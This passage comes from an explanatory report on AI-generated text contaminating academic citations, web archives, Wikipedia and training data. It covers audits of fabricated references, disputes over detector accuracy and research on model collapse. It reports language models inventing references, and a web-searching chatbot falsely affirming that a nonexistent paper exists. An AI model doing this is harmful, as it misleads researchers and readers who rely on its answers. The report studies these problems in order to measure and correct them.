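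The evidence for backdating goes beyond late registration, which could also result from a scholar depositing a genuine 2021 article in 2026. None of the 1,655 records links to an original publication, as records of deposited articles normally do. Websites exist under both journal titles, but they issue DOIs that lead nowhere, and at least one displays the serial number of a real Chinese journal. The name Elena Vasquez also appears often on papers dated 2020 to 2023, although it is typical of models released in 2025.

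Software that checks only whether a cited work exists would pass a reference to any of these papers, because each DOI leads to a document. In May 2026, Semantic Scholar had indexed none of them, and no real papers had cited them yet. So far the contamination is mostly confined to Zenodo and DataCite, but any database that takes in DataCite's records could import it.

### Counts from conferences

Researchers have checked computer science conferences especially closely. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and its staff confirmed 100 fabricated references in 53 of them. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 66 of the 100 references as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. A couple should have been obvious to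 anyone who read the reference list, such as one whose author was "Firstname Lastname".

GPTZero's count comes to about one paper in 90. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) estimates a much higher rate for the same conference. It found that roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS 2025, and at the security conference USENIX Security, had at least two references that were probably fabricated. Its count includes real titles with largely wrong author lists, which may explain some of the difference, though GPTZero counted some of those too. The two teams also separated doubtful from confirmed cases differently. The roughly fivefold gap gives some idea of how uncertain such counts still are.

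*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) identified about 300 papers with citations to non-existent works at six recent language-processing conferences, half of them at EMNLP 2025. The organisers of ACL 2026, another large conference in the field, then found such citations in over 100 papers that they had already accepted. ACL says that human experts confirmed every case.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined research on computing education, a field less likely to attract heavy users of AI. Its authors checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed 30 as fabricated, in 14 papers. In the proceedings of the field's SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The authors still consider such references relatively rare.

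### When the detector is at fault

In January 2026, Kemal İlter reported that 17 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no identifiable work. He withdrew the figure in November. He rechecked the same papers in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14 percent.

The first audit read citations from PDF files, where the space between a DOI and the next word often disappears. The software took both as one long identifier, failed to find it and recorded a phantom. It also mistook bits of tables for references. When İlter went back to the authors' source files, he could trace 731 of the 939 supposed phantoms to a reference, and none of the 731 was fabricated. The software had also extracted no citations from 16 papers, including three that contained nine of the 13 actual fabrications.

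Zhao and colleagues also had to extract references from PDFs for about 39 percent of arXiv submissions, so the same faults could have affected their results. But they subtract the share of references that had no match before 2023, which removes such errors as long as they occur at a constant rate. İlter's estimate is 0.14 percent, and even the upper end of his margin of error, 0.25 percent, is below their 0.39 percent for arXiv. However, that margin assumes that references are independent, and 11 of his 13 fabrications came from just two papers. He sampled only 50 papers, so one more with many fabrications could have changed the result considerably.

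İlter's second audit also shows how detectors miss fabricated references. Nine of the 13 fabrications were what he calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One cited the real paper "Self-Refine" under its correct arXiv number, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Anyone who looked up the number would find a paper with nearly the same title. The automated pass had classified eight of the 13 as partial matches, a category of 277 references, most of which turned out to be real works.

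Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five detection tools on 104 references they had already checked by hand. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 bad references but flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker missed 15 bad references and flagged 20 sound ones. If one reference in 300 is fabricated, a tool that flags half of the sound ones raises about 150 false alarms for each fabricated one.

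Badalova and Mayr's test is a good reason to distrust unchecked flags, but a weaker reason to distrust audits in which people or further searches confirmed them. Russinovich and colleagues, who built RefChecker for their conference audit, searched the web again for doubtful cases. They report that usually fewer than 1 percent of references were bad, which would be impossible if their version had flagged half of the sound ones. The references in Badalova and Mayr's test also came from only three documents.

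### Other possible causes

The evidence that language models are responsible is mostly statistical, because nobody can tell from a fabricated reference alone who or what invented it. Zhao and colleagues estimated from the wording of abstracts how heavily authors in each arXiv subfield use language models. Subfields with heavier use had more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers.

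The timing fits less well, because the steep rise began about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues attribute the lag to publication delay, which they put at 100 to 200 days, but that would explain the whole lag only if most authors began using the models in late 2023. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newer products that search the web and assemble references automatically may have caused the rise. This seems plausible, but they do not test it.

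Paper mills are another possible source. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues found 11 papers with the same two core authors in one surgical journal in a single year. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. Mills can use language models too, so the references they fabricate may still be AI-generated.

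People also fabricated references before language models could produce them, as the citing papers from 2019 and 2021 in Aaron Tay's example suggest. In the *Lancet* data, the rate was about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, when few papers written with ChatGPT would have reached print. By early 2026 it was 56.9. If the older causes had continued at the same pace, they would account for roughly 7 percent of the recent rate. They may have grown, and Topaz and colleagues say that more activity by paper mills or changes in which journals the archive includes could explain part of the rise. But most of the rise must have a new cause, and language models are by far the most likely one.

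### Bans and desk rejections

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that authors would face a one-year ban if a submission showed clear signs that they had not checked a language model's output. These signs include fabricated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make further changes. According to TechSpot, moderators must verify the evidence first, and authors can appeal. After the ban, authors must have a paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before arXiv will take their work again. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation".

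A headline in Times Higher Education called the ban "welcome but unenforceable". Before the ban, arXiv's moderators missed about four in five fabricated references, and a penalty deters people only if they expect to be caught. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's papers by machine for about four cents each, but human checking costs far more. For the 2026 meeting of ICLR, another AI conference, GPTZero flagged 9,000 of 700,000 citations for human review, according to *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026). Checking those at ten minutes each would take 1,500 hours.

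Conferences have responded in different ways. The NeurIPS board said it was monitoring developments, a reply that the blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) mocks in its title. ICLR rejects affected submissions without review and treats fabricated references as a breach of its code of ethics. ACL's organisers withdrew acceptance from the 100 or more affected papers they had found, though some authors may already have booked travel. All the withdrawn papers must now be resubmitted in the normal way. Publishers have moved more slowly. Taylor & Francis returns articles with suspicious references to their authors, and PLOS told Retraction Watch it was still "exploring options" for screening everything.

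EMNLP has the strictest policy. It plans to use GPTZero to check every reference in papers submitted to its 2026 conference. A single unverifiable reference may get a paper rejected and all its authors barred from submitting to the 2026 and 2027 conferences. Senior members of the programme committee will examine flagged references before anyone is punished. They will need to be careful, because only 13 of the 326 doubtful references that İlter reviewed after his automated checks turned out to be fabricated.

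## How much AI-generated text is on the web, in its archives and in reference works?

Software cannot look up who wrote a web page, so researchers who want to know how much of the web comes from language models have to use detectors. These programs estimate from word choice and sentence structure whether a model produced a text. Recent estimates range from a tenth of pages to half of new articles, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

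### Five measurements of the web

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) measured AI use on newly published websites. They drew 33 monthly samples from the Wayback Machine, covering August 2022 to May 2025, and took the oldest saved copy of each page. They ran the longest paragraph of each English page through a commercial detector, Pangram v3. The detector classified about 35 percent of sites newly published in the first half of 2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from roughly none before ChatGPT.

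Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, found significant signs of AI authorship in 10 percent of a random sample of 10,000 English web pages. Their study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used both old and new pages from the July 2026 crawl by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies a large part of the public web about once a month.

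The highest figure comes from Graphite, a marketing firm. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026) covers 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl. Models wrote most of the text in 35.9 percent of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release, and in 48 percent a year after that. The share has stayed close to half since early 2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reported this as a sign that the feared takeover had not yet happened. Graphite sells advice on getting traffic from search engines and chatbots, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it published its data and its detectors' error rates.

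*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites and counted a site only if models had written most of its prose. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent data and the largest sample, 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots.

| Source | What it counts | Share | Detector | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
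| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, mid-2025 | 35% | Pangram v3 | None on texts over 50 words, in small tests |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% | Open Pangram | About 1% false alarms |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | 1.4–1.8% false alarms, 0.1–2.0% misses |
| He and Govindan | English-language sites, January–July 2026 | 21% | Binoculars, on 15 pages per site | 0.12% false alarms, about 2% misses |
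| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | 24% | Open Pangram and Binoculars | Estimated, and corrected for |

### Why the figures differ

Pew's figure is low partly because many pages in its sample are older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35 percent, the same as Dolezal and colleagues found for new sites. The match may be partly luck, because only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, and Pew warns that they are not a random subset. Pew's post-ChatGPT pages also span more than three years, whereas Dolezal and colleagues' figure covers a few months.

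Graphite's figure is higher because it covers only articles and listicles, which companies publish in bulk to attract search traffic. Graphite counts an article as AI-generated only if AI wrote most of its text, so a loose definition does not explain the difference.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8 percent of English-only pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, more than three times Pew's share. This gap is harder to explain, because both studies used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, a free version of the Pangram detector, and their latest snapshots are a month apart.

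One difference is that Pew reports the share of pages its detector flagged, while Visokay's team corrected for the detector's mistakes. If a detector flags a share *f* of all pages, wrongly flags a share *a* of the human-written ones and catches a share *c* of the AI-written ones, then the true share is

(*f* − *a*) ÷ (*c* − *a*).

For Pew, *f* is 10 percent and *a* is about 1 percent. In Visokay's benchmark tests, Open Pangram caught 72.5 percent of English text that models had written in full. Using that value for *c* raises Pew's 10 percent to about 13 percent, still far below 33 percent.

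Another difference is that Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42 percent of everything Common Crawl had saved. Pew describes no such minimum. If the excluded pages contained no AI text, the 32.8 percent figure would fall to about 19 percent when all English pages are counted. The two corrections together close most of the gap, but only under generous assumptions. Pew's text files also include menus and footers, which may hide signs of AI in the main text. The two teams also set different thresholds for flagging a page.

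Visokay's correction has weaknesses, so its published range of 22.9 to 24.4 percent is probably too narrow. The team measured false alarms well, by running the detectors on pages that Common Crawl had saved before 2022. Open Pangram flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages and 28.5 percent of those mixing English with another language, so raw counts can be badly wrong. But nobody has a set of real web pages known to be AI-written, so the share of AI text that a detector catches has to be estimated from benchmarks, where it ranged from 66 to 100 percent for English. Binoculars, the team's other detector, did little better than chance on real pages.

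He and Govindan also relied on Binoculars, but they combined its scores from 15 pages per site, which cancels out many errors. They call their 20.9 percent a lower bound because Binoculars often misses text from the newest models. However, other errors may push the figure up. They measured their false-alarm rate of 0.12 percent on sites from 2014, but the method classified 2.0 percent of sites as mostly AI-written in late 2022, when few people had used ChatGPT. Either earlier writing tools had already produced many sites, or the method makes more mistakes on recent sites than on old ones. One site it is known to have misclassified hosts the Bible. Binoculars looks for text that language models can predict easily, and they can predict the Bible easily because it appears so often in their training data.

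### Has growth stopped?

Visokay found that the share of all pages with AI text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. This seems to conflict with the plateau Graphite found.

The AI-written share of the whole web can keep rising after the share among new articles levels off, because new pages keep replacing old ones. Suppose a fraction *r* of the web turns over each year, a share *q* of the new pages is AI-written, and the pages they replace have the same AI share as the web as a whole, *p*. The web's AI share then rises by *r* × (*q* − *p*) a year. If *r* is constant and *q* stays at one half, this rise gets smaller each year as *p* grows, but Visokay and colleagues found that it got larger. So either pages are turning over faster, or the AI share is still climbing in the kinds of page that Graphite leaves out. Pages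 that combine English with another language fit the second explanation, since their annual rise went from 2.7 percentage points to 9.2.

AI text is most common on the sites that other sites link to least. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by how many links they receive and how important the linking sites are. In the lowest tier, which includes small businesses and personal sites, 27.5 percent of pages had AI text. The share was 11.6 percent in the highest tier, which includes WordPress.org, Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and about 6 percent on American government and university domains. The two lowest tiers accounted for nearly four fifths of the increase in AI text since 2021.

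That is mildly reassuring for people who get their facts from well-known sites, but search engines also lead people to obscure ones. When He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, about two thirds returned at least one mostly AI-written site in the top 20 results. Graphite reports that AI-written articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT, and suggests this is why companies stopped increasing their output of such articles. Both findings may be right, since they concern different search services.

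### Is AI text contamination?

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web had changed as its AI share grew. To measure variety, they represented the meaning of each page as a list of numbers and calculated how close pairs of pages were. Pages were more alike in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47), and AI pages were on average 33 percent more similar to one another than other pages were. The tone also became more positive. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI pages had an average positivity score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other pages.

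The team did not find a significant rise in false statements as AI text increased. A language model extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people searched for evidence about them. Months with more AI text had, if anything, slightly fewer claims that the checkers could refute. Most of the American adults the team surveyed believed that false statements increase with AI text.

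This result is useful, but the test could easily have missed a modest increase. Each checker handled five pages, so the team examined at most 250 pages over 33 months, or seven or eight a month. The test also counted a claim as false only if the checkers found evidence against it. If a model invented a satisfied customer for a plumber's website, the checkers would probably find no evidence either way, so the claim would not count as an error.

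The share of AI text on the web is not the share of bad records. Visokay's 24 percent includes pages that a person wrote and a model edited. A hair salon's home page may well give customers the right address and opening hours even if a chatbot wrote it. Anonymous web pages also had little provenance even before AI text became common. In 2015, few people knew who had written a hotel's description of itself, although they could safely assume it was a person.

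The case for calling AI text contamination is much stronger when people use the web as a sample of human writing. Suppose a sociologist tracks the mood of new web pages using Dolezal's scores. If every page were human-written, the average would be 0.34. With 35 percent AI text it is

0.65 × 0.34 + 0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 0.47,

so the web seems to have become more than a third more cheerful without any human writer cheering up. Some of the difference between the two groups may come from the sort of page people use AI for, since advertising was cheerful long before ChatGPT.

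### The end of wordfreq

Wordfreq, a widely used database of how often people use words in many languages, is no longer updated because of AI-generated text. Its creator, Robyn Speer, built it from large collections of text, including text from the open web. In September 2024, Speer announced the decision in a note called *Why wordfreq will not be updated*. "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans," Speer wrote. The data had always contained spam, but it was manageable and often easy to identify, whereas text from language models passes for real language.

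Contamination was one of Speer's reasons for stopping work on the database. Speer also objected to how generative AI had taken over research on language, and did not want to work on anything that could benefit generative AI or that people could mistake for it. Someone with a different view of AI companies might have kept the database going with a warning.

Pew's data suggest that the warning would have had to be serious. Bestvater and colleagues counted 27 words and phrases that language models favour, such as "delve", "tapestry" and "testament", in pages published after ChatGPT's release. Their combined frequency rose from about 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in 2026. Some of the increase may come from people picking up words from chatbots, which would be a real change in human usage of the kind wordfreq was meant to measure. Nobody can tell from the counts alone how much comes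 from those people and how much from AI-generated text.

Correcting the counts is harder still because newer models use words and punctuation at different rates from older ones. The favoured words had nearly reached their present frequency by early 2024 and then levelled off, though the AI share kept growing. Em dashes stayed fairly flat until 2025 and then roughly doubled. In the linguist's formula, (1 − *s*) × *h* + *s* × *m*, the models' rate *m* is therefore changing as well as their share *s*, so a correction based on the models of 2023 would be wrong for those of 2026.

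### Faithful copies of a changed web

The Wayback Machine's records are still accurate when the archived pages contain AI text, because they only show what each address served on a given date. An archive that tried to keep out AI text would be a less faithful record of the web in 2026, and historians studying the spread of such text would lose their evidence.

Dolezal and colleagues could estimate the AI share for September 2022 or March 2024 only because the Archive had kept dated copies from those months. Later researchers can use the same copies to repeat the work with better detectors. Visokay and colleagues likewise relied on Common Crawl's older snapshots to measure their false alarms.

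A capture date, however, proves only that a page existed by then. A copy from 2019 is almost certainly not a chatbot's work, but a first copy from 2025 may contain text that someone wrote in 2010 and only recently put online, or that the crawler had not reached before.

### Publishers that block the archive

Web archives are also missing pages because news publishers fear that AI companies will collect their articles from the Wayback Machine to train models. The New York Times is "hard blocking" the Internet Archive's crawlers, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. A Times spokesperson said the Wayback Machine gives AI companies access to the newspaper's articles without authorization.

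WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (April 2026) reported that 23 major news sites and Reddit were blocking the Archive's main crawler. Lozo (2026) gives a total of 241, which includes other kinds of sites. In May 2026, the journalism publication Nieman Lab counted more than 340 American local news sites that limited the Archive's access. Techdirt notes that many of them belong to five large chains, so a few corporate decisions probably explain much of the number.

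Like link rot, the resulting gaps are a loss of records, not contamination, but they can be permanent. If the crawler never saved a page and the publisher later changes or deletes it, outsiders cannot retrieve the original. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* notes that publishers sometimes soften claims or remove quotations after publication, and that journalists have used archived copies to detect such changes.

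The Guardian's arrangement does less damage than an outright block. According to WIRED, the newspaper lets the crawler in but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public pages and out of the interface that programs use for bulk downloads. The saved copies could be made public if the newspaper changed its mind, whereas lifting an outright block would allow only future articles to be saved.

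Blocking crawlers could also worsen contamination indirectly, by keeping human-written pages out of archives. Newspapers have a reason to block crawlers, while people who publish AI-written pages to attract visitors usually want to let them in. If an archive has 100 pages, 24 of which contain AI text, and publishers withdraw ten human-written pages, the share with AI text rises from 24 percent to nearly 27, though nobody has added anything. Estimates from Common Crawl cover only pages that its crawler can reach, so they may somewhat overstate the AI share of everything people publish online, and nobody has measured by how much.

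### Wikipedia's share of AI text and its rules

The 11.6 percent for Visokay's top tier, which includes Wikimedia's sites, is an average over several hundred very different domains, so it is a poor guide to Wikipedia itself. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff made the first substantial estimate for Wikipedia in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024). They ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on newly created articles, with each set to flag 1 percent of articles from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The detectors flagged over 5 percent of the new English articles from August 2024, and smaller shares in German, French and Italian. The flagged articles were typically of lower quality, and many promoted a business or a point of view.

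Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches students to write for Wikipedia, published a more detailed check in January 2026. Pangram flagged 178 (just under 6 percent) of the 3,078 articles that people on Wiki Education courses had created since 2022. Only about 7 percent of the flagged articles had fabricated sources, but more than two thirds cited real sources for statements those sources did not contain. This supports the suspicion of Mohammad Hosseini and others that counting fabricated references misses most of the problem.

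Both figures are for new articles, and the second comes from a group with supervisors. Most of Wikipedia's text was written before ChatGPT's release, so the AI share of the whole encyclopedia is presumably much smaller.

Each language edition of Wikipedia makes its own rules. In August 2025 the English edition extended speedy deletion, in which an administrator removes a page without the usual discussion of about a week, to pages that a model evidently wrote and no person reviewed. The signs include remarks addressed to the chatbot's user and references to works that do not exist. arXiv now bans authors for similar signs. In March 2026 the English edition prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite article text. Editors may still use them to suggest small corrections to their own writing and, under certain conditions, to translate articles from other editions.

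The deletion rule is probably easier to apply than the general ban because it depends on evidence that anyone can see on the page. An editor who removes the chatbot's remarks and cites real sources still breaks the ban but is hard to catch.

### What revision histories make recoverable

Wikipedia keeps every saved version of an article, with the time of each edit and the account or address that made it. If an article existed before ChatGPT, its last version from November 2022 is a baseline free of chatbot text, which anyone can compare with today's version. When editors catch someone pasting in AI text, they can list and check that person's other contributions. Few other shared knowledge stores make these checks so easy. Administrators can also restore a deleted page if it turns out to have been sound.

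An article's edit history records which account added the words, but not whether a person or a model composed them. Reverting is simple if the AI text came in with the latest edit. After two years, though, other editors may have corrected it, added to it and moved parts of it elsewhere, so somebody has to separate the good changes from the bad by hand. An article that began as AI text has no earlier version to restore, so editors must check it, rewrite it or delete it.

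In a small edition, that can be true of nearly the whole encyclopedia. In 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written more than 20,000 articles on the Scots Wikipedia, many of them in English with altered spellings. No language model was involved. The articles stayed up for years because hardly any Scots speakers were editing. They were easy to find because Wikipedia's software had recorded all the teenager's edits, but replacing them required people who could write Scots, and the edition had never had many.

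Jacob Judah described the decline of the Greenlandic Wikipedia in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025. It had about 1,500 articles when Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned the language, took over running it, and people who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all of them. More and more of the text came from machine translation, and one article gave the population of Canada as 41. Wehr deleted most of the articles. The full revision history was available, but most of the articles had no good earlier version to restore, and too few Greenlandic speakers came forward to write new ones. In 2025 Wehr asked for the edition to close, and the Wikimedia committee responsible for languages agreed.

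## Does contamination spread and reinforce itself?

Even closing a whole edition of Wikipedia does not remove the copies other people have already made of its content. A store gets worse only as fast as people add new bad records if nobody copies the existing ones, but if people or programs do copy them, it may keep getting worse even after the original source of errors has stopped adding them.

### How an invented reference comes to look real

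Invented references often originate when someone asks a language model for literature on a subject. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models hallucinated between 19.9 and 91.4 percent of the references they produced, depending on the model and the date. Authors discard many of these. Suppose one author keeps an invented reference with a plausible title and publishes a paper with it in the reference list.

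If Google Scholar processes a reference list and finds no document with a cited title, it may create a citation-only entry. Tay suspects that it does so only once several papers have cited the title. The entry has no abstract and often lacks other details, but it shows a citation count. It can then spread to library search systems and reference managers. Some journal platforms link each reference to the reader's own library. For an invented work, the link can open what looks like an ordinary catalogue record, with an option to order a copy.

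A later author who looks up the title finds an entry that other papers have cited. A careful author would try to get the paper, but someone in a hurry might assume it exists only in print.

Chatbots that search the web can make the same mistake. Google Scholar blocks most automated visitors, so a chatbot rarely sees the entry, but it can find papers that cite the invented work. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to locate the nonexistent paper with 43 citations. It replied that the paper existed and, as its source, gave a journal's web page that only cited the paper. The paid version sometimes recognised the fake because it found the social media post that had exposed it, but its answer depended on how the question was worded. A chatbot can therefore pass on a fabricated reference without inventing anything. Tay compares this to "citogenesis", the web comic xkcd's word for an error that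 passes from Wikipedia into a published source, which Wikipedia then cites as proof.

Search tools built for academic literature mostly avoid the problem. They search a fixed collection in which every passage has an identifier, and the model may cite a passage only by its identifier. Ordinary software then checks that the identifier exists and fills in the full reference. This prevents the model from making up a title, though it can still misdescribe what a real paper found.

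### Copying references

Authors copied references without checking them long before chatbots existed. Tay cites a 2003 estimate by Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury that only about 20 percent of authors read the original papers they cite. Simkin and Roychowdhury inferred this from repeated misprints. If dozens of papers give the same wrong page number for a famous article, most of their authors probably copied it from one another. The estimate may be too low, because someone can read a paper and still copy its details from another reference list. But nobody can have read a paper that doesn't exist, so anyone who repeats an invented reference has either copied it or taken it from a model.

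Zhao and colleagues measured how often a reference led to no real publication but was already listed on Google Scholar because other papers had cited it. The rate has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they audited. Copying may not explain all of the rise, because a model can generate the same invented title for several authors independently.

They warn that these entries may start to make fabricated references harder to detect, and their own audit is an example. Because of its rule for accepting titles found on Google Scholar, the audit did not count an invented reference as fabricated once several papers had cited it. If someone repeated the audit in five years with the same rule, the number of fabricated references could appear to fall because more papers had cited the old ones.

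Zhao and colleagues also expect future models to learn today's invented references from the papers they train on. Tay doubts this, because any one such error makes up a tiny fraction of the training data. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but Tay's argument is stronger for individual titles. Models learn facts roughly in proportion to how often those facts appear in the training data, so they are unlikely to learn a title that appears in three papers.

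### The simplest case of model collapse

Training on AI-generated text can also do harm when none of the text is false. Model collapse is the loss of accuracy and variety in models trained over successive generations on the output of earlier models. The simplest case uses a normal distribution, or bell curve. The first step is to draw *n* numbers from the curve and calculate their mean and their variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The next step is to discard those numbers and repeat the process with *n* new ones, drawn from a bell curve with that mean and variance.

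The variance tends to shrink because any set of numbers lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one. If you use the maximum-likelihood estimate, which divides the sum of squared distances by *n*, the expected variance after each round is

(1 − 1/*n*) × the previous variance.

With *n* = 100, the variance is expected to fall by 1 percent a round, so about 37 percent of it remains after 100 rounds. With *n* = 1,000,000, 100 rounds would remove about 0.01 percent.

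Dividing by *n* − 1 instead corrects the bias but does not prevent the collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that even with the corrected estimate, the variance eventually shrinks to zero while the mean drifts further and further from its starting value. Chance makes each round's variance a little too high or too low, and these errors compound. A fall of 10 percent followed by a rise of 10 percent leaves the variance at 99 percent of its starting value, and later rounds no longer have the original numbers to correct the error.

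Rare content disappears first. If a word occurs once in every million words on average, a random sample of a million words has a 37 percent chance of missing it. A model that learns only from that sample will never use the word, and neither will models trained only on its output.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using text from Wikipedia articles. They trained each new version on passages the previous version had written. The models kept some of what they had learned but became worse at predicting real text, and some of their output was bizarre. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team kept a random 10 percent of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

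### What happens if the old data stay

The abstract of that paper calls the resulting defects "irreversible", but anyone who still has the original data can train a new model on it.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters if model-written text replaces older training data or is added to it. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, had each model write a new set of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. Errors on held-out stories rose each round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the team added the new stories to all the earlier ones. More data alone did not explain the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the team replaced the old stories with ever larger sets of new ones.

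They also proved a version of this for linear regression, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to data from the model before. If new data replace old, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, and the error added in round *i* shrinks as 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the error never rises more than about 64 percent above the first model's, however many rounds there are.

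This is compatible with the proof by Shumailov and colleagues, which covers only chains that discard all earlier data. But models can still lose some details when their average error is limited. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models to generate pictures of faces, errors rose slowly even when data accumulated. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

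### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that trained it called this collapse because they counted any increase in error, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no collapse in the same chart because the error had stopped growing.

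Schaeffer and colleagues think the worst predictions rest on the unrealistic assumption that each round's training data replace the last. Nobody deletes the internet after training a model, and AI companies already hold large collections of older human text. Even in the simple case where data are replaced, total collapse takes longer the more data there are. With all the public text in the world, people could train trillions of models before noticing its onset. Schaeffer and colleagues do expect rare material to be lost, but say that nobody knows how much or how quickly. Some of them also worked on the 2024 paper, so they are not neutral.

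Later experiments suggest that the kind of synthetic text matters a great deal. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models. Training on web pages that another model had rephrased did no harm. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Models trained only on textbook chapters that another model had written from scratch did noticeably worse. The study covered only one generation, so it provides little evidence about what happens when each new model trains on the previous one's output.

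*It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias and several universities, describes small models trained entirely on synthetic text. The largest conventional model, with about 600 million parameters, came within 0.7 points of Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3-0.6B on open-ended tasks and within 4.7 points on multiple-choice tasks, after far less training. It did much worse on tests of broad web knowledge. The synthetic text was based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles, and the team generated about 100 training items from each passage. The method avoids contaminated web pages by relying heavily on Wikipedia, a shared knowledge store, so an error in one passage could end up in many training items.

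Theorists are studying when models can safely train on a mixture of real and synthetic data. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), training stays stable if the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that even a model trained only on another model's output can avoid collapse if that other model learns from stable sources. However, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

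This warning is less alarming if "collapse" means that errors stop shrinking rather than grow without limit. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) shows that if a fixed share of the data is synthetic, the error never falls below a certain floor, however much data the developer adds. Training in two stages removes the floor, but developers presumably have to know which data are real to do this.

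In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) measured how much fresh human text it takes to stop the decline. The main experiment used simple models that predict each word from the two before it, and text from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Le trained 12 successive generations and counted the rarer words that remained in the training text.

| Training text in each generation | Rarer words left after 12 generations, relative to the start |
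|---|---|
| All from the previous model | 20% |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% |
| All earlier text kept | 100% |

With any amount of fresh text, the decline eventually levelled off, and keeping all the text prevented it. Filtering that favoured typical text made the decline worse. One filter kept the output that was most probable when judged against a separate sample of human writing, and it left only 2 percent of the rarer words. A developer who cleans training data by removing anything unusual could therefore speed up the loss.

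Keeping old text also doesn't help when the world changes. Le trained models on 2,000 fictional facts, some of which changed between generations. Models that inherited what their predecessors had learned did better while the facts stayed the same, but gave more outdated answers once the facts began to change.

### Answers that narrow

Collapse through training takes several generations of models, but a chatbot that searches the web can read its own earlier answers as soon as someone publishes them. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this in *RAG Collapse* with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Druck and Smith both work for Graphite, the marketing firm that measured the share of AI-written articles.

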